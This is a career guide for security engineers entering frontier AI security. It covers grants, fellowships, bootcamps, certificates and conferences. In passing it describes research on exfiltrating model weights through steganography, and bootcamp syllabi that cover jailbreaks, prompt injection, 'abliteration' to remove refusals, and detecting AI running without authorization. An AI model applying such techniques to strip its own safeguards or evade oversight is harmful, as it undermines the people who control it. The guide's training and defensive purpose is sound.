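An engineer could use a project grant before changing careers, to produce the work sample that BlueDot wants to see while staying in their job. Options for someone who wants to start an organization include Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator and the seed funding described in BlueDot's *Grants*. Someone who wants to run a course could look at Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*.

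### A worked application

Imagine a security engineer who has run access control at a payments company for six years. Two AI companies have turned the engineer down because of gaps in machine-learning infrastructure. The engineer wants four months of living costs, a course and one conference trip. All the figures here are illustrative:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Living costs, four months at $4,000 | $16,000 |
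| Health insurance, four months at $600 | $2,400 |
| Course on machine-learning infrastructure | $1,500 |
| One conference: ticket, travel and lodging | $1,800 |
| Set aside for tax | $3,300 |
| Total | $25,000 |

The budget covers modest expenses and does not replace a salary. Without the insurance and tax lines, it would come to $19,300, which BlueDot would treat as a Rapid Grant, though a very large one for that program. At $25,000, it qualifies for a transition grant. The engineer can use Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, to look up what funders have paid for similar plans.

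A career-transition grant may be taxable even if the funder doesn't issue a tax form. BlueDot calls its payment a fellowship grant, neither a salary nor a fee for services. As a British organization, it doesn't issue W-2s or 1099s, the forms that report income to the American tax authorities. It tells grantees to ask a qualified adviser in their own country about tax.

Neither BlueDot's nor Coefficient Giving's published terms mention health insurance or visas, and under BlueDot's agreement grantees are not its employees. An American who resigns should therefore expect to arrange their own insurance, and anyone whose visa depends on their employer should see an immigration lawyer before giving notice. Someone who keeps a job while using a smaller grant should check their contract's rules on outside income and ownership of spare-time work.

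Here is a weak statement of purpose for the same engineer:

> I have worked in cybersecurity for six years and am passionate about AI safety. AI is the most important technology of our time, and it must be secure. This grant would let me take a break from my job to learn more, attend a major conference and build my network. I learn fast and hope to join a leading AI company.

Many other applicants could have sent this. It includes no plan for the reviewer to judge and no evidence that the engineer has done anything yet. "Take a break" may also make the reviewer think that the engineer could pay for their own break.

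A stronger version uses the same facts:

> For six years I have controlled who can reach the servers of a payments company. I want to do this for the clusters that train frontier AI models. A spy or dishonest employee who copied a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and use it to plan attacks that kill large numbers of people. In September two AI companies rejected me after technical interviews. One said I did not understand how training jobs share hardware. I have since rented a small cluster and published a note on how one job could read another's files. With a four-month grant, I would take an infrastructure course, test three more weaknesses of this kind, publish the results and show them to engineers at one conference. After eight weeks I would ask two practitioners whether an AI company could use the work. If they said no, I would switch to intrusion monitoring, which is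 closer to what I do now. I would apply for jobs from the third month. Without a grant I would study at weekends, which I expect would take over a year. My savings would last three months, and I need them for the job search afterwards.

This is about 200 words. It uses the rejections as evidence of a specific gap, which answers the objection that an experienced engineer should simply apply for jobs. The eight-week check lets the engineer change the plan. For Coefficient Giving, most of the third paragraph would move to the proposal, leaving room in the personal statement to explain how the engineer came to care about the risk.

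Funders say little in public about individual refusals. The LTFF went further than most by publishing fictionalized lists of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The criteria of the programs still open suggest that a security engineer is most likely to fail for one of these reasons:

- The engineer could make the same move without the grant, or already has equivalent funding.
- The application explains why security matters to a company but never connects the work to catastrophic risk.
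- The engineer has announced an interest in AI but done nothing about it.
- The plan consists of reading and courses, with no point at which anyone could tell whether it was working.
- The request belongs elsewhere, such as a master's degree sent to BlueDot or a software tool sent to a career program.

An engineer with a good plan can apply to Coefficient Giving and BlueDot at the same time, as long as each funder knows about the other application. It would be unwise to resign before one of them has confirmed the amount and the payment date.

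## Fellowships and incubators for experienced security people

A career-transition grant pays for time, but the grantee still has to find a worthwhile project and someone qualified to criticize it. A fellowship usually provides both. Two programs are specifically for people who already have a security career. Heron's fellowship can be done alongside a job, and Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator pays a salary to people who want to take charge of an unsolved problem. Anthropic and MATS, a research training program in Berkeley and London, also accept security people, along with many others.

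| Program | Time | Place | Pay | Supervision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 4 months, 8–30 hours a week | Remote, with shared offices in three cities | $1,000–$2,000 per stage | Expert advisers for each small team | Career connections |
| Navigators | 6 months to 2 years, normally full-time | A hub city or remote | Current salary, up to a cap | Advisers, grantmakers and other participants | Possible funding for a new organization |
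| Anthropic | 4 months, 40 hours a week | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week in the US | Anthropic researchers | Possible extension or job offer |
| MATS | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week | Berkeley or London; sometimes remote | $1,600 a week, plus housing | A mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager | Possible 6- or 12-month extension |

MATS is the next to open applications, on December 17, for a cohort that runs from June 1 to August 20, 2027. Anthropic set an October 18 deadline for its January cohort but accepts applications all year. The call for Navigators gives no closing date. Heron does not seem to have announced another round.

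### Two meanings of "security"

A fellowship with "security" in its name may involve protecting AI systems or using AI to attack and defend ordinary software. Only the first is frontier AI security. Two projects by MATS fellows show how different the work can be.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues studied how an attacker who controls a server running a model can steal the model's weights by hiding pieces of them in its ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. They treated this as a formal game between attacker and defender. They proposed a way to verify the model's answers that provably limits how the attacker can use them, and stated what the defender has to trust for the proof to hold.

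Xiao, Killian and colleagues instead measured how well AI agents break into other people's software. They collected 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed attacks worth $4.6 million in total on the contracts that were exploited after the models' training data ended. The result helps people judge how dangerous the models are, but a job doing this kind of work would not count as a placement in frontier AI security.

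Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the first paper and Nicholas Carlini the second. Both are potential mentors for Anthropic's security fellows, so fellows in the same program could do either kind of work. Applicants can learn more about the work from the list of mentors and projects than from the program's name.

### Heron's part-time fellowship

Heron's fellows work in small teams on a project that should produce a publishable paper, an open-source prototype or a technical report. *Heron AI Security Fellowship* also mentions prizes for the best papers. *AI Security Fellowship*, a second listing for the same program, gives the project areas as AI infrastructure security, attacks on models, and technical AI governance, which includes ways of checking that developers follow rules. It also says fellows get computing power and access to commercial models. Most of the project areas concern protecting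 AI systems, though a project on attacks could be closer to testing chatbots than to protecting model weights.

Heron AI Security asks applicants for less than a job application would. They rank three projects, describe their main specialty and say how many years they have spent in it. A work sample is optional. Applicants also state how many hours they can realistically work each week, and on which days, because Heron tries to form teams whose members are free at the same times. They must also say whether they can legally work as a contractor where they live, which could exclude someone whose visa ties them to one employer.

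Heron's partner is Apart Research, a remote organization that tries to turn technical people into published AI safety researchers. Apart starts people in weekend hackathons and moves those who do well into longer programs. It wants to let experienced people prove themselves "without disrupting their careers", which fits Heron's audience. The application form describes the fellowship as "powered by Apart Research". Presumably Apart runs much of the program while Heron contributes security knowledge and contacts, but the public descriptions don't cover how the two divide the work.

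The two listings link to the same form but give different deadlines, December 27, 2025 and January 3, 2026, so Heron probably extended the deadline by a week. A four-month program that began soon afterwards would have ended by the summer of 2026. Heron does not appear to have published the cohort's size, the fellows' names or a date for a second cohort.

That makes it hard to recommend the fellowship on results. Both listings also carry a notice that AI generated their text. The first lists pay of $1,000 to $2,000 per stage, while the second lists the same range without mentioning stages. Prospective fellows should ask Heron how many stages there are, how many people finished last time and what they produced.

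### Where Heron came from

In 2024 Open Philanthropy granted $139,228 to a national effective altruism group in Israel. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Israel Information Security Talent Development* describes the project as a pilot program to develop security talent, but gives little other detail. The results would be useful to know because few funders had paid for an experiment of this kind.

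Heron is probably the best match for experienced security people. By November 2024, the "Heron Program for AI Security" was looking for freelance writers for a monthly newsletter, according to an advertisement on Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Writers*. It offered them $1,000 for three articles. The program already had a mailing list, and the newsletter's intended readers included security professionals, AI safety organizations and people who write standards. Heron seems to have started by informing and recruiting people, then added the research fellowship about a year later.

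The evidence for a link is circumstantial but fairly good. Heron launched with Open Philanthropy's support at about the right time and for much the same purpose, and it has strong ties to Israel. In December 2025 it co-ran an event at Tel Aviv University with the AI Security Forum, which organizes events for people working on securing AI. The forum names Ezra Hausdorff as Heron's director and one of the event's organizers. Tel Aviv is also one of the three hubs of Heron's fellowship.

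Still, there seems to be no public confirmation that the pilot became Heron, and Effective Altruism Israel could have used the money to run a separate course. If the pilot did become Heron, a fairly small grant helped create an organization that was still advising people two years later. That would be a respectable result for a pilot, even though it isn't yet known whether the people Heron advised changed jobs.

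### The Navigators Incubator

Coefficient Giving created Navigators because it thinks some important problems have nobody responsible for solving them. Participants spend six months to two years researching one problem and developing a plan. The ideal result is a proposal for an ambitious grant, a founding team, and a project that could grow to $10 million or more. The funder expects most people to need about a year, but it offers up to two so that participants have a steadier income.

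The first cohort is the clearest example among these programs of work that protects AI systems. Its six problems match the six rows of Chaver's headcount, from theft of weights to AI running without authorization. The cohort would not suit a security engineer who wants to use AI to find bugs in hospital software.

Coefficient Giving says it will aim to match a participant's current salary up to a "generous cap", which it hasn't published. For someone between jobs, it will use a reasonable benchmark instead. The program also pays for research expenses, conferences and shared office space. Participants can move to a hub such as San Francisco, London or Washington, or stay where they live and travel for about a week each quarter. Coefficient Giving won't sponsor visas, but will support people who work remotely from their own country.

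Applicants can come alone or in a team of up to three. Coefficient Giving is looking for experience such as:

- building facilities to security level 5, intelligence work or offensive security for a government;
- research on tamper-resistant models or backdoors;
- security at an AI company, a large cloud provider, a hardware maker or a government contractor;
- exceptional ability in a related area, such as writing standards or designing AI firmware.

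The incubator favors applicants who have thought deeply about existential risk but doesn't require it. This is less strict than the condition for Coefficient Giving's career grants, which makes sense if experienced security leaders are harder to find than people who worry about AI. The incubator also asks that applicants be able to turn a vague problem into steps without anyone assigning them, an ability many senior engineers lack.

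Acceptance doesn't guarantee project funding. Participants submit a proposal through the normal grant process, and if no suitable project emerges, Coefficient Giving helps them look for a job. They might also start a new team inside an existing organization or found a company, in which case Coefficient Giving would introduce them to investors without taking a stake.

A founder who quits a job to write a proposal normally bears the whole risk of rejection, but the salary here covers most of it. The remaining risk is spending a year on a plan that only one funder is likely to want. An applicant could reduce that risk by asking, before joining, which other funders or customers would pay for a solution.

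People who already have a team and a plan may not need an incubator. Coefficient Giving also offers seed funding of $2 million to $20 million for founding teams to launch and expand an AI safety organization over 18 to 36 months. It does not require low salaries.

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have announced anyone selected for the first Navigators cohort. Their backgrounds will be worth checking when it does, because "exceptional" could describe a former head of security or a promising 28-year-old researcher. The results will also be hard to count, because two years of salary for full-time work on weight theft is close to a job placement.

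### Anthropic's security fellows

Anthropic runs several fellowships, including one for AI security. Fellows work 40 hours a week for four months on a research project, with an Anthropic mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Constellation, which runs the program's Berkeley workspace, handles applications.

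Anthropic looks for offensive security experience, such as penetration testing, vulnerability research, bug bounties and published vulnerabilities, as well as experience with machine-learning experiments. Applicants must be fluent in Python. But they don't need a doctorate, published papers or previous machine-learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's careers notice *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The penetration tester with four years' experience could reasonably apply, provided they can write research code.

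In an earlier advertisement, Anthropic said it wanted people to accelerate "defensive use of AI to secure code and infrastructure", which is AI for cyber defense. Because the program also includes Warr, who leads the technical work of Anthropic's infrastructure security engineering team, some fellows may protect AI systems instead. Applicants who prefer one kind of work can say so during project selection.

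Fellows mainly use outside tools, such as open models and publicly available services, so they are unlikely to learn how Anthropic controls access to its own training clusters. An infrastructure engineer who wants that experience needs a job on the security team. The fellowship therefore suits someone moving into research better than someone who wants to keep running defenses.

Anthropic doesn't promise fellows a job, though it says between a quarter and a half of fellows in earlier cohorts received an offer. It does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work full-time in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and live there during the program.

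### MATS and its systems security track

MATS is a better fit for people who want to protect AI infrastructure. Its *Systems Security* track covers data centers, computing clusters, hardware supply chains and model weights, and explicitly excludes jailbreaking (prompting a model to ignore its rules). Applicants should have deep expertise in security or systems work, with fluency in a field such as cryptography, operating systems or chip security. Machine-learning expertise helps but is not essential. Successful applicants have come from technology companies' security teams, government security work and hacking competitions.

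Within a track, applicants choose "streams", each run by one or more mentors. The autumn 2026 cohort, which finished on December 4, could choose from streams with very different amounts of supervision:

- A stream on data center hardware looked for side channels, meaning information that leaks through something like a power supply or a cooling system. Its mentors worked alongside fellows for two to four hours a week and also held an hour of check-ins.
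- The SL5 Task Force planned to build a prototype data center to security level 5 with AI companies. Its mentors offered at least an hour's meeting a week and daily written updates.
- A stream on verifying how people use AI computing power offered about an hour a week, remotely from Washington.
- Halcyon, which funds new organizations, offered founders 45 minutes every two weeks and otherwise left them to build.

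The summer 2027 streams may differ. A senior engineer may prefer Halcyon's loose supervision, but someone who has never done research would probably get more from the hardware mentors.

Warr has also led a MATS stream. MATS's *Keri Warr* page lists work on moving AI companies to security levels 4 and 5, including securing supply chains and clusters and preventing the theft of model weights. Fellows need some experience of software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and ideally depth in two of them. Warr wants people who will choose work that is useful within 12 months over a more impressive project. The work is close to what an AI company's security team does, so this stream may be the best trial of such a job.

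Halcyon's stream covers both securing AI systems and defending other systems. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* page lists protecting weights and building secure computing clusters, along with AI for cyber defense and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. Founders choose their own project, so a fellow can do either kind of work.

MATS selects people in two stages, first for tracks and then for streams, and contacts their references. It took about two months to make offers for the winter 2027 cohort. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a specific test allows it, and may be disqualified if they do. Unlike Anthropic's fellowship, MATS can arrange a J-1 visa for the United States, but it offers no visa support in London.

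Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's backing can apply to stay for another six or 12 months. MATS pays $7,680 a month during this extension and accepts more than 80% of applicants. The extension gives security engineers a more realistic amount of time to build and test a defense than 12 weeks, but they would have to quit their job rather than take a short leave.

### Policy and other fellowships

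Security people who would rather write rules than build defenses have a few other routes, including a year-long fellowship for mid-career cybersecurity professionals at New America, a think tank in Washington. Its *Fellowship Program Overview* says that fellows spend the first nine months on professional development and an independent research project. The 2025 class had eight fellows, and their subjects included AI, according to New America's *Announcing the 2025 #ShareTheMicInCyber Fellows* (2025). The program mostly covers cybersecurity in general, so a fellow who wants to work on frontier AI has to propose it.

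GovAI, an AI governance research organization, runs a shorter fellowship. Its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes a three-month program in which fellows work on a research project, and which is open to established professionals who are new to the field. It could suit someone who has spent years writing security standards and now wants to write them for AI companies. RAND also takes fellows in technology and security policy, and its work on protecting model weights makes it the most obvious host for someone interested in AI security.

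Policy fellowships can lead to frontier AI security jobs, since Chaver's list of shortages includes people who write standards, although the fellowships themselves don't involve protecting a particular AI system or using AI for defense. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is a route into safety research more broadly, so it's worth checking that it has a suitable mentor and project for a security engineer before applying.

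Apart Research and Atlas Computing have offered a part-time fellowship on software verification. Apart's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* explains that as AI makes code easier to produce, the hard parts become deciding what the code should do and checking that it does so. Fellows work on these problems in small teams with mentors. The fellowship is mainly about making software trustworthy, including software written by AI. It overlaps with securing AI systems only when the software runs or protects a model.

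### What the pay amounts to

As a first comparison, the table below shows each stipend divided by the stated hours. It treats four months as 17 weeks and assumes three stages for Heron, whose total depends on the number of stages. The last column shows the stipend minus the salary that someone earning $200,000 a year would give up.

| Program | Total hours | Stipend | Per hour | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
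| Heron, 8 hours a week | 136 | $3,000–$6,000 | $22–$44 | Gain of $3,000–$6,000 |
| Heron, 30 hours a week | 510 | $3,000–$6,000 | $6–$12 | Depends on the job |
| MATS | 480 | $19,200 | $40 | Loss of about $27,000 |
| Anthropic | 680 | $65,450 | $96 | About zero |

Unless Heron's payments rise with the hours worked, fellows who work more earn less per hour. If there is only one payment, it comes to $7 to $15 an hour for someone working eight hours a week and $2 to $4 for someone working 30. The money is best seen as a thank-you and doesn't justify cutting paid hours.

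Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to almost exactly $200,000 a year. An engineer earning $300,000 would give up about $33,000 over the four-month program, or about $50,000 over 12 weeks at MATS. MATS offsets some of the loss with free housing and weekday meals, but an engineer who still has to pay a mortgage at home saves much less than one who can give up a rented apartment. Joining Navigators could cost nothing or a great deal, depending on how high the cap is.

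These figures leave out bonuses, company shares, tax and any time without work after the program. Someone on $200,000 loses nearly $17,000 for each month without work, so a two-month job search would cost more than the whole shortfall at MATS. Unpaid leave with a right to return may therefore be the most valuable thing an engineer can arrange. Twelve weeks of leave for MATS is easier to ask for than four months for Anthropic, which narrows the financial gap between the two for anyone whose employer will agree only to the shorter leave.

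### For someone who cannot leave a job

Heron's fellowship best suits an engineer who has a family to support or a manager who won't grant leave. Fellows keep their salaries, work from home and find out whether they enjoy research before giving anything up. The work takes eight hours a week, which fits into one long Saturday or a few evenings.

But it also adds up to only 136 hours, less than three and a half weeks of full-time work, compared with 480 hours for MATS fellows. Fellows also spend part of each session remembering where they left off. Someone who works two evenings a week and loses an hour each time loses a quarter of the project's hours. At 15 hours a week, the total rises to 255, a little over half of MATS's, but few people can keep that up for four months alongside a demanding security job, where a single incident can take up two weeks of spare time.

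Teammates can continue the work when one member is busy, but each fellow also depends on people who have their own jobs and may live in distant time zones. Payment at each stage gives fellows a reason to finish, but $1,000 is a weak incentive for someone who earns that in about ten hours. Heron does not appear to have published a completion rate, so it is unclear how often fellows fail to finish.

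Project choice matters more for a part-time fellow than for a full-time one. 100 hours can be enough to produce a useful threat model for one part of a training cluster, or a useful test of one existing defense. Developing a new way to verify what thousands of chips are computing would probably take longer, and a half-finished prototype may have no value to an employer.

If Heron doesn't run another round, the alternatives are mostly exceptions made by full-time programs. MATS may let an unusually strong candidate with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week at half the stipend, though not if they come to the United States on a J-1 visa. Some MATS mentors also accept remote fellows. Navigators may also take exceptional people part-time, and 20 hours a week for a year would allow far deeper work than any of the shorter fellowships. An engineer who is unsure about these programs could first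 spend a weekend at one of Apart's hackathons.

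## Short bootcamps and what they teach

A one-week bootcamp fits into annual leave, unlike most fellowships. Some free courses on frontier AI security teach security to people who already work on AI, and others teach AI to people who already work in security. The AI Security Bootcamp, created by Pranav Gade of the London AI company Conjecture, has used both approaches.

### From four weeks in London to one in Singapore

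The first AI Security Bootcamp took place in London from August 4 to 29, 2025. In *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, Gade, Michelfeit and Li (2025) asked for applicants who cared about AI safety, had trained or tested deep-learning models and could program in Python. Security experience was optional. They expected anyone new to deep learning to catch up first, for example with the material from ARENA, a machine-learning course for people interested in AI safety.

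The London syllabus began with ordinary security, including cryptography, Linux and attacks on network protocols. It then covered AI infrastructure, including containers (which isolate programs that share a machine) and a case study of a supply chain attack. The final lessons covered attacks on AI models, such as hiding a trojan in a model or copying it by querying it. Gade and colleagues planned to start each day with a lecture or a close look at a real vulnerability, then have participants program in pairs until dinner and read in the evening. In the optional fourth week, participants would work with a mentor to build a defense, reproduce a major attack in a safe setting or try to break into a system with permission.

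The second run, in Singapore from April 20 to 26, 2026, reversed the design.

| | London, 2025 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | AI safety researchers and engineers | Security professionals |
| Length | Four weeks, the last one optional | Seven days, after preparation at home |
| Places | 20 | 10–12 |
| Expected knowledge | Deep learning and Python | Security; no AI experience |
| Selection | Form, simple coding test, conversation | Form, short work exercise, 30-minute interview |
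| Costs covered | Course, travel, lodging, weekday lunches and dinners | Course and lodging; limited help with travel |

The Singapore syllabus dropped the introductions to cryptography, Linux and networks, which most security professionals don't need, and left the basics of AI for participants to learn beforehand. On the first day, participants were to map possible attacks on a particular AI deployment, which they would then attack and defend during the week. The next two days covered backdoors, theft of model weights, jailbreaks, prompt injection and "abliteration", which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests.

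The remaining days went well beyond most security training. They covered flaws in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and ways to detect an AI running without authorization. Participants would also study a data center's power supply and physical security, staff vetting, AI control, and how hardware could help enforce a treaty on AI.

The organizers wanted this breadth because they thought existing training concentrated on attacks like prompt injection and neglected other threats to frontier AI. That explains the syllabus better than it explains the new audience, since AI researchers have the same gap in their training. The organizers don't seem to have said publicly why they changed audiences.

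Several factors probably explain why the course is short and aimed at security professionals. 80,000 Hours believes AI is easier to learn than security. If so, teaching AI to security people for a week should produce a useful engineer sooner than teaching security to AI people for a month. A shorter course is also easier to attend for someone with a job. The Singapore bootcamp overlapped with the hacker conference Black Hat Asia and ended two days before DEF CON Singapore, so some of the intended audience would already be in the city. Nitzan Shulman, Heron's head of cybersecurity, led the security teaching.

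The entry standard was a little unclear. One version of the call asked for at least five years of hands-on security experience, while another encouraged anyone with a strong background in one of the subjects to apply. The organizers gave priority to people interested in frontier AI risk or in work involving sophisticated attackers.

The best evidence that the course went ahead is the listing for *AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, an evening event in Singapore on April 23. According to the listing, bootcamp participants would attend, including security professionals from Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, IBM and Niantic, and PhD researchers from Cambridge and UC Berkeley. The organizers seem to have found the mid-career people they wanted, though they didn't limit the course to industry. They do not appear to have announced a third run.

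### One day on remote attestation

AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* outlines a free course that covers fewer subjects and spends longer on each. The course lasts two to six weeks, is organized by Wrena Sproat and Caleb Parikh, and is for people who want to learn security to make AI safer. Like the London run, it doesn't require a security background.

Each day covers one weakness and one control that counters it. The morning lecture usually examines a past incident in which the control was missing. Eight of the ten days in the outline have a historical case, such as the 2013 theft of customer data from the retailer Target or the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. After the lecture, participants spend about seven hours building the control in pairs, and some evenings end with a tabletop exercise.

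The second day covers remote attestation, a way for one computer to check what software another is running. Its weakness is that a compromised machine can misreport its own condition. The historical example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. It also hid its changes to the industrial controllers' code from engineers who inspected that code on an infected computer.

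Attestation gets around this by relying on a separate chip, usually a trusted platform module (TPM). It works in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
2. The TPM combines each fingerprint with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value + fingerprint). Software can add to this record but can't rewrite it without restarting the machine.
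3. A second computer, the verifier, sends a random number. The TPM signs that number together with its record, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with the values it expects from approved software. If they match, it can release a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

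An engineer can practice this at home on a virtual machine with a simulated TPM by recording the normal values, changing one startup file and watching the check fail.

Stuxnet is a good example of malware that makes a machine misreport its state, but attestation might not have stopped it. Some of its drivers carried valid signatures made with stolen keys, so a verifier that accepted any signed driver would have let them through. A verifier with a strict list of approved fingerprints might have caught them on the Windows computers, but the controllers that ran the centrifuges would also have needed a trustworthy way to report their own code. Attestation at startup also does little against an attacker who takes over an approved program once it is running. A good instructor would spend part of the day on these limits, which matter as much as the mechanism.

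The next day builds on this one with GPU confidential computing, which keeps weights in a protected part of the chip that even the server's administrator cannot access. The weights' owner still needs attestation to confirm that the chip is genuine and the protection is on before sending the key. The fourth day covers side channels, which can defeat this protection.

An experienced security engineer would probably find these hardware days more useful than the second week, which covers familiar subjects such as network segmentation and intrusion detection. But it would be unwise to plan around the course, because there seems to be no public record of dates, participants or results. AI Security Forum invites people to register interest in a "future bootcamp", but it is unclear whether one has already taken place.

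### What the grants paid for

In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $223,134 for a "Cybersecurity Bootcamp" at Conjecture, according to *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures says the grant supports a four-week course on securing advanced AI systems, with twenty participants.

This was almost certainly the London run, since the length, number of places and timing all match. Gade worked at Conjecture, and the call for applicants credited Open Philanthropy's support. Neither the funder nor the organizers seem to have explicitly connected the grant to that run. The grant is easy to confuse with an earlier one, only $435 larger, that Open Philanthropy made to Conjecture in 2023 for the ARENA course.

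The bootcamp grant comes to about $11,157 per place, or roughly $560 per weekday. It had to cover paid instructors, exercise writers, travel, lodging and food. A second run could reuse some of the exercises and might cost less. No attendance figure appears to be public, but if only 15 people attended, the cost was about $14,900 each.

For comparison, the University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety*, an eight-week research bootcamp in the summer of 2026, charged £3,000 and offered scholarships. The university may subsidize the course, so its fee doesn't show that Conjecture overspent. For a charity, the cost of a place also matters less than how many participants end up in the field.

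Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 to UC Berkeley for an AI red-teaming bootcamp led by Professor Andrew Reddie in the summer of 2025. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The number of places was not published, so the bootcamp's cost per person can't be compared with Conjecture's. Going by Chaver's list of shortages, red-teaming was probably less neglected than the AI infrastructure taught in London.

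Neither grant was clearly for retraining mid-career security professionals. The Singapore run did recruit them, but its funding does not seem to be public.

### Certificates for securing company AI

Commercial AI security courses are easier to find and are held more often. Most prepare people to protect the AI tools that ordinary companies buy or build.

*SecAI+* is a typical example. CompTIA, which sells widely used IT certificates, launched it on February 17, 2026. The one-hour exam has up to 60 questions, some of which require candidates to perform a task. CompTIA recommends three to four years of IT experience, including about two in security.

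Securing AI systems accounts for 40% of the exam. Using AI for ordinary security work makes up 24%, governance and compliance 19%, and basic concepts 17%. In the objectives that CompTIA (2025) published before the launch, securing AI systems includes filtering prompts, limiting how many requests a user can make, masking sensitive data and monitoring a model's answers. Model theft is one of 21 listed attacks and weaknesses, along with hallucinations and overreliance. The entry closest to the hardware days described above covers encrypting data while it is in use. The objectives don't mention attestation, side channels or the physical security of a data center.

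This syllabus suits someone who has to approve a bank's customer service chatbot. The bank doesn't own the model's weights or control the cluster that trained it, so its security team can leave both to the supplier. But the syllabus would give a candidate little to discuss in an interview about keeping a foreign intelligence service out of a training cluster.

Several companies sell preparation for such exams. CIAT (2026), a California college, offers a five-day SecAI+ bootcamp online, with unlimited attempts at the exam for up to 180 days afterward. Bilginc's *AAISM* is a two-day course for a certificate in managing AI security, with an emphasis on governance and risk. It starts at €2,593 plus tax, or about €1,300 a day. The London bootcamp cost its funder less than half that per person per day, including lodging and travel.

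Some commercial training is more technical. In the autumn of 2026, the security company SpecterOps launched a course with OpenAI that includes eight hours of practical work on prompt injection and jailbreaks (Lagonsin, 2026, *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*). Participants get access to OpenAI's latest models. Schroeder (2026), in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence*, presents the course as training in how to build, evaluate, attack and defend language models and agents. It would suit a penetration tester better than SecAI+ because it gives them something to practice, but it still focuses on AI applications.

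A certificate may still help with a promotion or get a résumé past a corporate recruiter, but it looks like weak evidence of ability in frontier AI security. The shortages that Chaver and 80,000 Hours list are of people with particular kinds of experience, which an hour-long exam can't provide.

### How much fits into a week

The Singapore syllabus listed 26 topics and exercises, plus a possible visit to a data center. At eight hours a day, each would get about two hours, enough to understand an attack and perhaps carry it out once with help. The Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security would spend most of a day on a single control, so participants would have time to build a small working defense and see how it fails.

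After a good one-week bootcamp, a cloud security engineer should be able to trace a model's weights from storage to the GPU, point out where they are exposed and explain what confidential computing would protect. This helps in interviews and in choosing a specialty. The engineer still wouldn't know how to run the same defense across 10,000 GPUs, where every software update changes the approved fingerprints and a mistake could stop an expensive training run. People learn that by operating large systems. The gap is wider for an AI researcher, because security skill normally takes years to build and a month of exercises is only a small part of that.

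Few published studies measure what short AI security courses achieve. *Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners* (Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, 2025) reports on two versions of an evening course at Loyola University Chicago. The longer version had 12 two-hour workshops over six months, and 5 of its 26 participants finished. The shorter version had six weekly workshops, and 11 of 30 finished.

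In the shorter version, the average score on 15 questions about AI security rose from 20% to 56%, but 19 people took the test beforehand and only five afterward. Those five got 3, 6, 7, 12 and 14 answers right. The two highest scorers account for most of the improvement, and they may have known more than the others at the start. Only two people from the longer version answered its final survey, so the data can't support Nazari and colleagues' conclusion that the shorter version taught about as much.

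The practical problems they describe are more informative than the scores. Participants' skills varied widely, with some unable to unzip a file, and in the first two sessions people weren't ready to use the lab software. The AI Security Bootcamp's entry tests and preparation should prevent much of this. A course where everyone lives nearby and has cleared their calendar should lose fewer people than one held on weeknights after work. These advantages are plausible, but the organizers don't seem to have published completion rates or test results from either run.

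### Judging a syllabus

As with fellowships, a course's name is a poor guide to its content, and the daily schedule is more useful. An applicant can mark each session as familiar, new but irrelevant to the job they want, or new and relevant. If less than half of a week is new and relevant, reading about those subjects independently may be a better use of the time.

The next thing to check is what participants build. "Understand supply chain risk" could describe a slide. "Sign a model file, tamper with it and make the server reject it" describes an exercise that someone can show an employer. Organizers should be able to answer a few questions by email:

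- What will each person have working by the end of a typical day?
- Who teaches the infrastructure sessions, and have they defended a large AI cluster?
- How much of the preparation is compulsory, and what happens to people who haven't done it?
- Has the course run before, and could an applicant speak to two people who took it?

The access-control engineer whom AI companies rejected for gaps in machine-learning infrastructure would want a bootcamp to spend most of its hours on GPUs, containers and data centers. The Singapore syllabus gave those subjects about two of its seven days, so the engineer might learn more from a longer course on infrastructure alone. A penetration tester with four years' experience would have been a year short of the stricter version of Singapore's entry standard, but the looser version suggests that applying was still worthwhile.

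The four-week London course would have suited a software engineer with no security background better, provided they knew some deep learning. While no such course is open, they could take a basic security course and build one of the exercises described above. A small working attestation system, with a note on how to defeat it, would probably impress an interviewer more than a certificate of attendance.

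## Hacker conferences and invitation-only forums

Conferences are a good place for an engineer to show a small security project built at home to someone who could use it, because people from AI companies' security teams speak at them. DEF CON and Black Hat, held in Las Vegas each August, sell passes to the public. The AI Security Forum, whose meetings bring together 150 to 200 people, picks its guests from applicants.

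### How an event can lead to a job

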